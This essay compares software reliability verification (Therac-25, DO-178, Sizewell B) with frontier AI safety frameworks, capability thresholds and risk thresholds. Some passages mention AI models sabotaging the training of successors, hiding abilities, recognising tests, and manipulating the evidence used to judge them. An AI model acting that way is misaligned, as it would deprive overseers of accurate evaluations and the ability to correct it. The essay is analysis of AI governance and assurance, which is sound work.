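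Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that engineers often apply the rule where it isn't valid. It requires that:

- one trial doesn't affect the next, and the failure probability stays the same;
- testers notice every failure;
- future inputs come from exactly the same distribution as past ones.

They insist on "exactly" because of cases like these. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never appears in the service record but a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail repeatedly despite its perfect record, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but the program soon stopped working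 after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Ladkin and Littlewood also consider a supplier whose operating system has run for 100 million hours without failing at a particular safety function. The function needs a failure rate below one in ten million per hour, so 30 million hours would be enough under the rule. But an operating system's behavior can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so a trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown. Two runs are very unlikely ever to have had the same inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how the supplier could show that the customer's runs will resemble the recorded ones.

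### How much a clean record can change a belief

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by asking how much a clean record should change an assessor's mind. Suppose that the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is:

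t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. It needs about a billion hours without a failure to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion.

An assessor who starts out more optimistic needs less testing, but much of the conclusion then comes from that optimism. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, asks what could justify it. Good developers at the time delivered software with fewer than one defect per thousand lines of code. The best result Ladkin knew of was 0.04 per thousand, in a smart card system of 100,000 lines, which is still four defects. Not every defect is dangerous, but these figures don't justify assuming that a complex program will run for a million hours without a dangerous failure.

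### What engineers did about it

The committee that wrote DO-178B, the aviation software standard, knew of this difficulty. In a passage that Littlewood quotes, the standard states that the committee had hoped to set numerical requirements for the probability of software errors. It decided against them because existing methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed to the level required".

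Engineers still disagree about whether DO-178B's solution was a good one. Littlewood and Strigini had summed up the standard's position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people considered this a caricature. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend the standard, saying it was right not to ask for an impossible proof. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject that use of their argument. They accept that good practice is a reasonable way to try to build reliable software, but they see little hard evidence of how well particular practices work. They think engineers should state how confident they are in a claim, even when they are not very confident.

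Ladkin gave software companies blunter advice in 2005. He argued that testing, rigorous development and mathematical methods cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates, so it is "best simply to give them up". He said companies should instead measure what they have achieved and offer that as evidence. Ladkin did not object to statistics as such, and later defended their use in cases that meet their conditions. When Daniels and Tudor called the statistical treatment of software failures flawed, Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples did not meet those conditions.

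### The Therac-25

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, used very small probabilities with nothing to support them. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent a dangerous beam. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of this protection to software.

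In March 1983, AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes and combines their probabilities. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number. It also explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors from the analysis. The two probabilities therefore seem to cover only faults in the computer's hardware, though their labels suggest they cover every way the computer could make the wrong choice.

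Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some and seriously injuring others. After the second accident, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the position of a turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that this improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", but four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner think software probably also caused the accident that AECL had blamed on the switch. The Therac-20 contained one of the same programming errors, but its interlocks prevented injuries.

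AECL did include software in its later analysis, and assigned every kind of software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. Many of the results depended on that one number. A consultant AECL hired to inspect the code could not establish high confidence in two of the most dangerous functions. AECL then added interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

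The unsupported numbers were only one of several causes. AECL had also removed interlocks and failed to follow up reports of injuries. Leveson and Turner criticize such analyses for omitting whatever is hard to quantify, even when it matters more than what they include. The FAA's calculations omit software errors too, but the FAA requires separate evidence about the software. AECL's analysis had no such requirement, so omitting software errors left the machine's main safety mechanism unexamined.

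### Where failure rates can be shown

The argument rules out verifying extremely low failure rates for certain kinds of software, but it does not rule out numbers for software in general. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people cite them as having set a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In fact, they showed how much evidence each claim needs and left readers to judge whether it was feasible to gather.

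Engineers can verify modest failure rates. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. It was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, experts decided that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands, and engineers who re-examined the safety of the whole plant found that this was enough. Testers later ran about 46,000 demands without a failure, which is enough to support the original figure with 99% confidence.

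Sizewell B also has a much simpler backup without software. Littlewood suggests that engineers might be able to prove a backup like that free of design errors. If they are 99% sure of the proof, and the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, the chance that both fail could be as low as:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

This calculation assumes that a mistake in the backup's design is unrelated to failures of the main system. Littlewood considers that more plausible than the assumption that two complex programs fail independently. The calculation gives a lower figure than testing could easily show for the software alone, but it works only if the backup is simple enough to prove correct.

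Even very low rates are possible for a system that receives few inputs in real use and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure for the requirement of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
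| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They consider these figures optimistic because slower systems usually do more work on each input, and testers also need time to check the answers. Flight control software is in the top row, and nobody can change how often it needs to act.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should estimate a failure rate where they can, and gives an example of how an arbitrary number can do harm. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup fails at a rate of 10⁻² and the separate part at 10⁻⁵. Analysts sometimes give software an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the separate part look like the main problem. But if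 the program's true rate is 10⁻², the program and its backup fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as the separate part, so the engineers would be improving the wrong component.

Computers have also become much faster. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations, in less than four hours. Testing every input leaves no failure rate to estimate, provided the requirements are right and the test equipment behaves like the real equipment. But Ashmore accepts that continuously running software is different. To show a failure rate of one in a million per hour with 99% confidence, it would have to run for 4.6 million hours.

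Littlewood and Strigini agree that fast computers have made larger tests possible. But with millions of results, the main doubt shifts from the size of the sample to whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the automatic checker can detect a wrong answer.

### One in a billion chatbot sessions

For an AI model, the closest equivalent of a flight hour may be a session (one conversation or task). If a regulator limited some harmful failure to one in a billion sessions, verifying that limit would require three billion representative sessions without a failure. No developer could get people to check that many before release, but a chatbot with 300 million sessions a day would reach three billion in ten days. The software engineers could not run enough trials, but for a product used on this scale, the number of trials is not the main obstacle.

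A bigger obstacle is that the record applies to only one version of the model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies software reliability theory to these models and warns that changes to the service can make earlier evidence less relevant. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, each update resets the count to zero. The ten-day wait to rebuild the record is short, but the public would be taking part in the test. Replaying old conversations through the new model before release would help only partly, because what users say next depends on how the model answers.

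Users also change, and some try to cause failures. Zhao argues that a model has no single failure rate, since people who use it differently will encounter different failures. A rate averaged over all sessions mostly describes ordinary users, not attackers. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) makes a similar point about the maintenance mode. A malicious insider who knows the right inputs could keep the software out of action almost continually, however rarely those inputs occur by chance.

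The rule also requires that every failure be detected. Someone who gets useful help with a weapon has no reason to report it, and any harm may happen months later, with no visible connection to the model. Suppose a developer detects only one harmful session in a hundred. Three billion sessions without a detected failure would then support a limit of one in ten million rather than one in a billion. In practice the developer would not know what fraction it was missing, so it could not correct for it.

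Developers look for failures before release, but a deliberate search doesn't measure how often those failures occur in real use. Zhao illustrates the difference with Adams's IBM faults. Removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Developers can get a rate from a targeted search by testing risky inputs more often than they occur and weighting the results to match real use. This requires knowing how common those inputs are, which is hard to determine for attacks nobody has invented yet.

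### One in 10,000 years

A per-session limit of one in a billion would also be far too loose for catastrophic failures. At 300 million sessions a day, it would allow about 110 failures a year. For harms that must not happen even once, regulators would need to limit the total risk per year.

Take a limit of one chance in 10,000 per year of a global catastrophe. This is 10,000 times looser than Russell's ceiling for human extinction. The same rule gives:

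3 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 years without a catastrophe

Heavy use of AI doesn't shorten the testing time needed. More sessions a year provide more evidence, but each session must then be safer to keep the yearly risk the same, so the two effects cancel out. Testing 10,000 units of an aircraft part at once shortens the test, but we have only one world in which to observe global catastrophes. Ten years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 26% a year, and only if AI systems and their uses had stayed the same throughout. Confirming Russell's ceiling this way would take 300 million years.

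The calculation applies only when the sole evidence is a clean record. Some researchers hope to estimate AI risk by modelling the steps that lead to a catastrophe, much as aircraft manufacturers combine the failure rates of parts. But Butler and Finelli's objection to voting among versions applies to any such estimate that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards without evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

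### Whether the comparison with aviation is fair

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed these limits with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers and the EU's AI Office at a workshop during the AI Action Summit. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier models are new and constantly changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the models have too many uses for anyone to estimate their risks easily. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began to discuss thresholds.

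The reply fairly answers the point about novelty, since regulators can set a limit before they have much data. It doesn't answer the software engineers, whose calculations give the same test times for a mature program as for a new one. The nuclear industry also had difficulty verifying such numbers when it began to rely on software. At Sizewell B, the software's share of the safety claim was only one failure in 1,000 demands. A later British reactor design called for a protection system with no more than one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B's whole protection system. Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged to find that this stricter requirement came without any matching progress in ways to check it.

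Participants at the workshop also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. Littlewood and Strigini see an advantage in numbers, because stating one can make it obvious that the evidence is inadequate. Who is right depends on whether the developer has to publish the uncertainty in its estimate.

### The burden of proof

Supporters of numerical limits can accept all these calculations and still conclude, as Russell does, that a developer should not release a system it can't show to be safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who work at the AI Now Institute, take a similar view of military and other safety-critical uses. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI companies of replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives that permit more risk. They argue that foundation models, the general-purpose models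 behind products such as chatbots, should have to meet established risk thresholds like any other system.

Littlewood and Strigini's work gives this argument some support. They saw three honest options when nobody can verify that a system meets a requirement: deploying it while admitting that confidence in its safety is limited, not deploying it, or openly relaxing the requirement. Relaxing the requirement would be a political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and they wanted people to treat it as one, without overstating the technical evidence.

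Regulators let the Airbus A320 carry passengers even though nobody could verify a failure rate for its software. They accepted assurance levels instead, and Littlewood thought the safety records of recent airliners had vindicated the engineers' confidence in them. He also pointed out that equally competent engineers had been wrong about Ariane 5, the European rocket whose first flight ended in disaster. Software can be much more reliable than anyone can prove in advance, so a lack of proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

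A limit that no developer can meet also gives none of them a reason to be more careful than the others. Developers could not demonstrate a one-in-100-million risk of extinction for a model with strong safeguards or for one with none, so both would stay off the market. The same would happen at one in 10,000 if a clean record were the only evidence. In practice this would be a ban on frontier models, at least until better evidence became possible. A ban may be justified, but its supporters would have to defend it as a ban, and the exact number would make little difference.

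The stakes do make the argument for refusing stronger for frontier AI than it was in aviation, because a global catastrophe might leave nobody able to find and correct the cause. When software contributes to a crash, regulators can ground the aircraft, investigators can look for the cause, and engineers can correct it in every other copy of the software.

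## The case that capability thresholds are AI's design assurance levels

AI developers have mostly avoided promising numerical probabilities of harm, which they could not verify. Instead, their frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, much as aviation ties the rigour of software development to the severity of a possible failure.

### How a framework works

A developer first chooses which catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon. For each one, it describes an ability that would make the catastrophe much more likely if the model had no safeguards. It then tests new models for that ability and promises certain safeguards for any model that has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve developers with such policies.

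The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches the lower of two thresholds, High, needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A separate governance framework explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

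Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, describes the first policy, from 2023. That policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were packages of safeguards tied to levels of ability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

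Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the policy has been at version 3.4 since July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the stricter measures alone, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The recommendations no longer use fixed levels. At each threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models won't cause the harm in question, because Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards will be enough. Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3" for one set of protections.

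### Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Only a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, have the skills to develop one. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace such a specialist for a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, from designing the weapon to releasing it. Anthropic measures this against what the team could have done using only the best AI models of 2023.

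In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders then scored their reports.

Some results suggest that the model helped a great deal. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is more than seven times the 16 hours the participants had.

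But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. A model like that can save a specialist weeks of work, but it can't replace one, which is the capability CB-2 concerns.

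Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have changed it. Mowshowitz said that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Earlier models had also been hard to classify. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said that its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear than for previous models and that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted how much that conclusion depended on labour-intensive tests with human experts.

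The judgement on Mythos 5.2 didn't determine whether the model would have biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers the model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company keeps these organisations' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

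Crossing CB-2 would have changed less than its definition might suggest. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. The harder requirement is in the column for the whole industry, where a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get reliably past its safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, but has not committed to reaching that level alone.

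Anthropic had also acted before the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though it judged that only CB-1 applied. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed. This would give developers a rule for decisions they now make case by case.

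### Why developers prefer ability to probability

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for using capability thresholds and compares several ways to decide when a model needs more attention. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

The simplest criterion is the amount of computing power used to train the model. It is easy to measure, but newer methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and a large model may be harmless. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

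At the other extreme, risk thresholds connect most directly to what society cares about, the Forum says. But risk is hard to estimate because there is little historical data on AI disasters, models may fail in unprecedented ways, and their effects depend on complicated interactions with people and institutions. Setting an acceptable risk would also require difficult public discussions about values. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capabilities are a better indicator of danger than computing power and are easier to measure than risk. Even so, the Forum thinks risk thresholds could be a better basis for decisions if reliable ways to estimate risk become available.

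The Forum cites aviation as an industry where risk thresholds work, because regulators there have data and understand how things fail. That is true of hardware such as pumps and processors, but the committee behind DO-178B rejected numerical requirements for software for much the same reason that the Forum avoids them in AI. Aviation software is therefore a better precedent for the Forum than the one it uses. However, the committee replaced numerical requirements with rules for how companies develop software, while AI developers replaced them with tests of what the finished model can do.

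### A comparison with safety integrity levels

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw the comparison with safety engineering more explicitly, suggesting that developers' levels, such as Anthropic's ASLs and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, could be an analogue of safety integrity levels (SILs). An engineer using SILs assesses the risk, sets a target level, works out how much the risk must fall to meet it, and decides how to achieve that reduction. A developer using a framework also goes from a hazard to a level, and then to protective measures.

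The York researchers call this only a potential analogue. Industry standards normally define SILs, while AI developers' levels are based on voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues would like standards for the individual hazards within each level, like the car industry's ISO 26262, although they note that engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

The comparison has two further difficulties. Capability thresholds don't include a band of failure rates, as SILs do, so they are more like design assurance levels (DALs). The ASLs that Feakins and colleagues cite come from Anthropic's 2024 policy, and by the time their paper appeared in March 2026, Anthropic had stopped building its recommendations around levels.

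The comparison with DALs comes out like this:

| | Design assurance level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it | Worst credible effect of a failure on a particular aircraft | Measured ability of a general model, sometimes also its use |
| What it demands | Evidence about requirements, code, tests and reviews | Mostly safeguards around the model |
| Who writes the requirements | An industry-wide standards body | Each developer |
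| Who checks | People who did not do the work, and the regulator | The developer, with some outside review |
| What follows a shortfall | The software does not get approval | The developer decides, unless a law intervenes |

### What sets the level

A DAL depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft, so the same program might be Level A in one aircraft and Level D in another. But a capability threshold applies to a general model whose uses nobody can list in advance. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such thresholds can miss important facts about how people will use a system after release.

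Still, a model's ability without safeguards indicates how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, and engineers assess much the same thing when they classify a failure condition in software. Neither assessment depends on how often failures occur, so an AI developer can decide how much protection a model needs without first solving the problem of measuring failure rates, which software engineers could not solve.

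One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on where a system is used. It covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mainly to systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors. The same model might fall below the threshold if it were used with less access.

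A model's abilities are harder to establish than the effect of losing an elevator, though. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't get its best performance. Anthropic (2026) admitted in a review of its first year under the policy that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

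When aviation engineers are unsure how severe a failure would be, they assume the worst credible failure condition. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Anthropic settled a doubtful case the other way with Mythos 5, judging the model to be below CB-2, though it added protections anyway. A rule closer to aviation's would treat a threshold as crossed until the developer could show otherwise.

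### What the level demands

A DAL governs how a company develops the software itself, but when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer mostly adds safeguards around it. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and measures to stop people stealing the model. The company also has its own testers look for weaknesses and pays outsiders who find them.

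This would be like adding an interlock to an aircraft or a radiation machine. An interlock can protect at least as well as careful programming, as the Therac-20's interlocks showed.

But once a developer depends on a filter to prevent a catastrophe, the filter is safety-critical software. If it is the main barrier between an attacker and help with a biological weapon, it would be Level A on aviation's scale. Anthropic instead promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier generation of the same technology. This sets a minimum performance but doesn't specify how the company must design a filter, who must review it, or what evidence is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the safeguards sections in the framework's second version generally don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework is therefore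 not much of a commitment.

Developers also adjust their filters after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model in the company's tests. Many of those questions were harmless, such as ones about lab results or symptoms. Fewer false alarms make a product more useful, but a developer needs separate evidence that the filter still catches dangerous requests.

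Anthropic's plans for its automated research threshold are closer to aviation's approach. The threshold applies to AI that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic says it will then keep records of all critical development activities, use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and systematically examine its models' tendencies. For the industry, it recommends code review and controls that apply even to a company's chief executive. These requirements govern how a company develops models, and they become stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

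### Who writes the rules and who applies them

DO-178 has had four versions in 29 years. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The 26 May version revised the definition of CB-2 about two weeks before the company released Mythos 5. Anthropic said the purpose was to track the danger more accurately, and a young field has good reason to correct its definitions quickly. Even so, a company that can change a threshold shortly before applying it has much more freedom than a manufacturer using DO-178C.

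Under DO-178C, a colleague can carry out an independent check, and AI developers could organise such reviews themselves. The larger difference is that an aircraft manufacturer must also satisfy a regulator.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. According to the outside review of version 3.1, Google DeepMind's decisions still rely on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and the new governance section is thin.

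A second decision about Mythos 5.2 shows why it matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for overall AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. METR's estimate and the threshold may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. But Anthropic decided both what counted as a doubling and whether its own model had met that standard.

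Companies have also dealt with their own shortfalls. In its first-year review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and designed tests in one domain that didn't provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The extension may have been sensible, but a manufacturer that missed a DO-178C objective could not rewrite the standard in response.

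The 2026 rewrite made the consequences of a serious shortfall less definite. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if safeguards weren't ready, but now says it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Its new safety roadmaps contain public goals, and it grades its own progress on them, but it says the goals are not hard commitments.

### Process commitments in the same documents

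Frameworks also contain commitments about how a company manages risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on consulting outside experts, allocating responsibility within the company, controlling changes to the framework, and detecting, investigating and reporting incidents. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and gives employees a channel for reporting possible violations of its policy.

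The risk reports have come to resemble safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its discussion of misaligned models into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that serious, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the latter partly with evidence about how Anthropic trained the models. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

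These process commitments are closer to what a DAL requires than capability thresholds are. A threshold mainly serves the same purpose as aviation's severity classes, which is to determine which systems need more protection. The activities that make up a DAL come afterwards, and their nearest equivalents in AI are reviews, development records and safety arguments. Even DO-178C can be understood as a safety argument, as Holloway and Graydon showed by writing that argument out in full. But DO-178C gives every applicant the same list of things to establish, while an AI developer largely constructs its own argument and chooses what evidence to include.

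Aviation also requires stricter development whenever a potential failure would be more severe. Anthropic's policy makes this kind of link at its threshold for automated research, since crossing it leads to closer monitoring of development and an outside review by at least one disinterested expert. But crossing either of the two weapons thresholds leads mainly to safeguards. AI assurance levels would need to tie every threshold to development requirements, including requirements for how carefully developers build the safeguards.

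Not every check in these documents would count as independent in aviation. The August risk report includes Claude's review of an assessment of risks from Claude models. This review might catch errors that people miss. But Anthropic warns in its own policy that very capable systems could manipulate the evidence used to judge them, so a review by the same family of models can't replace one by someone else.

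### Borrowed vocabulary

Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the language of safety engineering without its methods. Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established methods and terms. On that view, calling a capability threshold a safety level makes a company's internal policy sound like an engineering standard.

Feakins and colleagues apply this criticism in detail to safety cases for frontier AI. Traditional safety cases begin early in a system's development and continue until it goes out of service. Those written for AI usually try to show that a finished model is safe to release because testers haven't found it doing dangerous things. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and for which tests on the finished engine are only part of the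 evidence.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. Another proposal implies that a company's organisation and training culture matter only for models with limited abilities. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a well-run organisation matters most when a system is powerful and hard to understand. They argue that AI developers can't cite the success of safety cases elsewhere as a reason to trust their own safety cases unless they adopt the methods that made the others useful.

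Developers can reply that aviation gives them little to copy. Aviation reviewers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, but a neural network has no lines that correspond to "refuse to help with a weapon". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail the tests and safeguards that future models will need, but hopes its recommendations will become more specific. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect mathematical proof to be difficult to apply to large neural networks and consider the field's testing methods rigorous, but they still see developers' levels as something that standards bodies could build on.

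That reply explains why nobody can apply DO-178C to a neural network line by line, but not why development decisions that people can already describe should be left out. Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might document those decisions for weapons risks. It would start with the dangerous information in the training data and record why it could not remove all of it. Next, it would train the model to refuse harmful requests, record how that training can fail, and add a further measure to reduce the remaining risk. A named person would then have to accept the risk that was left, including side effects of the training such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

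## The case for using both, as aviation does

Aviation uses both numerical limits and levels of rigour. The limit of one in a billion applies to an aircraft losing its elevators, while the developers of the software that moves them must meet the Level A objectives. Some researchers want a similar division for AI. Society would limit the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would work to testable requirements derived from that limit.

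### Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's proposal

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of GovAI, make the fullest case for using both kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper with the same title as the OECD's workshop summary. They want companies to set risk thresholds, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives.

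Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they address the harm itself, while a capability threshold may cover a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also allow a company to compare dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biological weapons separately, by judgement, could accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without knowing it. They concede that a company could avoid this by estimating the risks without setting a limit. But a limit also requires the company to act on its estimates, and setting it in advance prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

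A limit on risk appeals to regulators because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. It stays valid when better safeguards appear, and companies have a reason to look for cheaper ones. But enforcing it takes a lot of expertise, because the regulator has to examine each company's estimates and may have to produce its own.

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attempt an attack and which targets are vulnerable.

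Koessler and colleagues discuss three further objections:

- **AI has too many uses.** Like electricity, a general-purpose model has consequences that its supplier can't foresee and isn't always responsible for. They reply that courts already face this problem, since contributing to a harm isn't always enough to make someone liable. Regulators could restrict the thresholds to, for example, single events that cause harm on a large scale.
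- **Companies may lower their estimates to stay under the limit.** Regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to split each scenario among separate assessors. One group might estimate the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen, and another the chance that they manage to release it.
- **People will disagree about the right limit.** Existing limits already vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British authority accepts one chance in a million per year when companies transport dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority accepts only one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The reply is that AI companies already make this choice implicitly.

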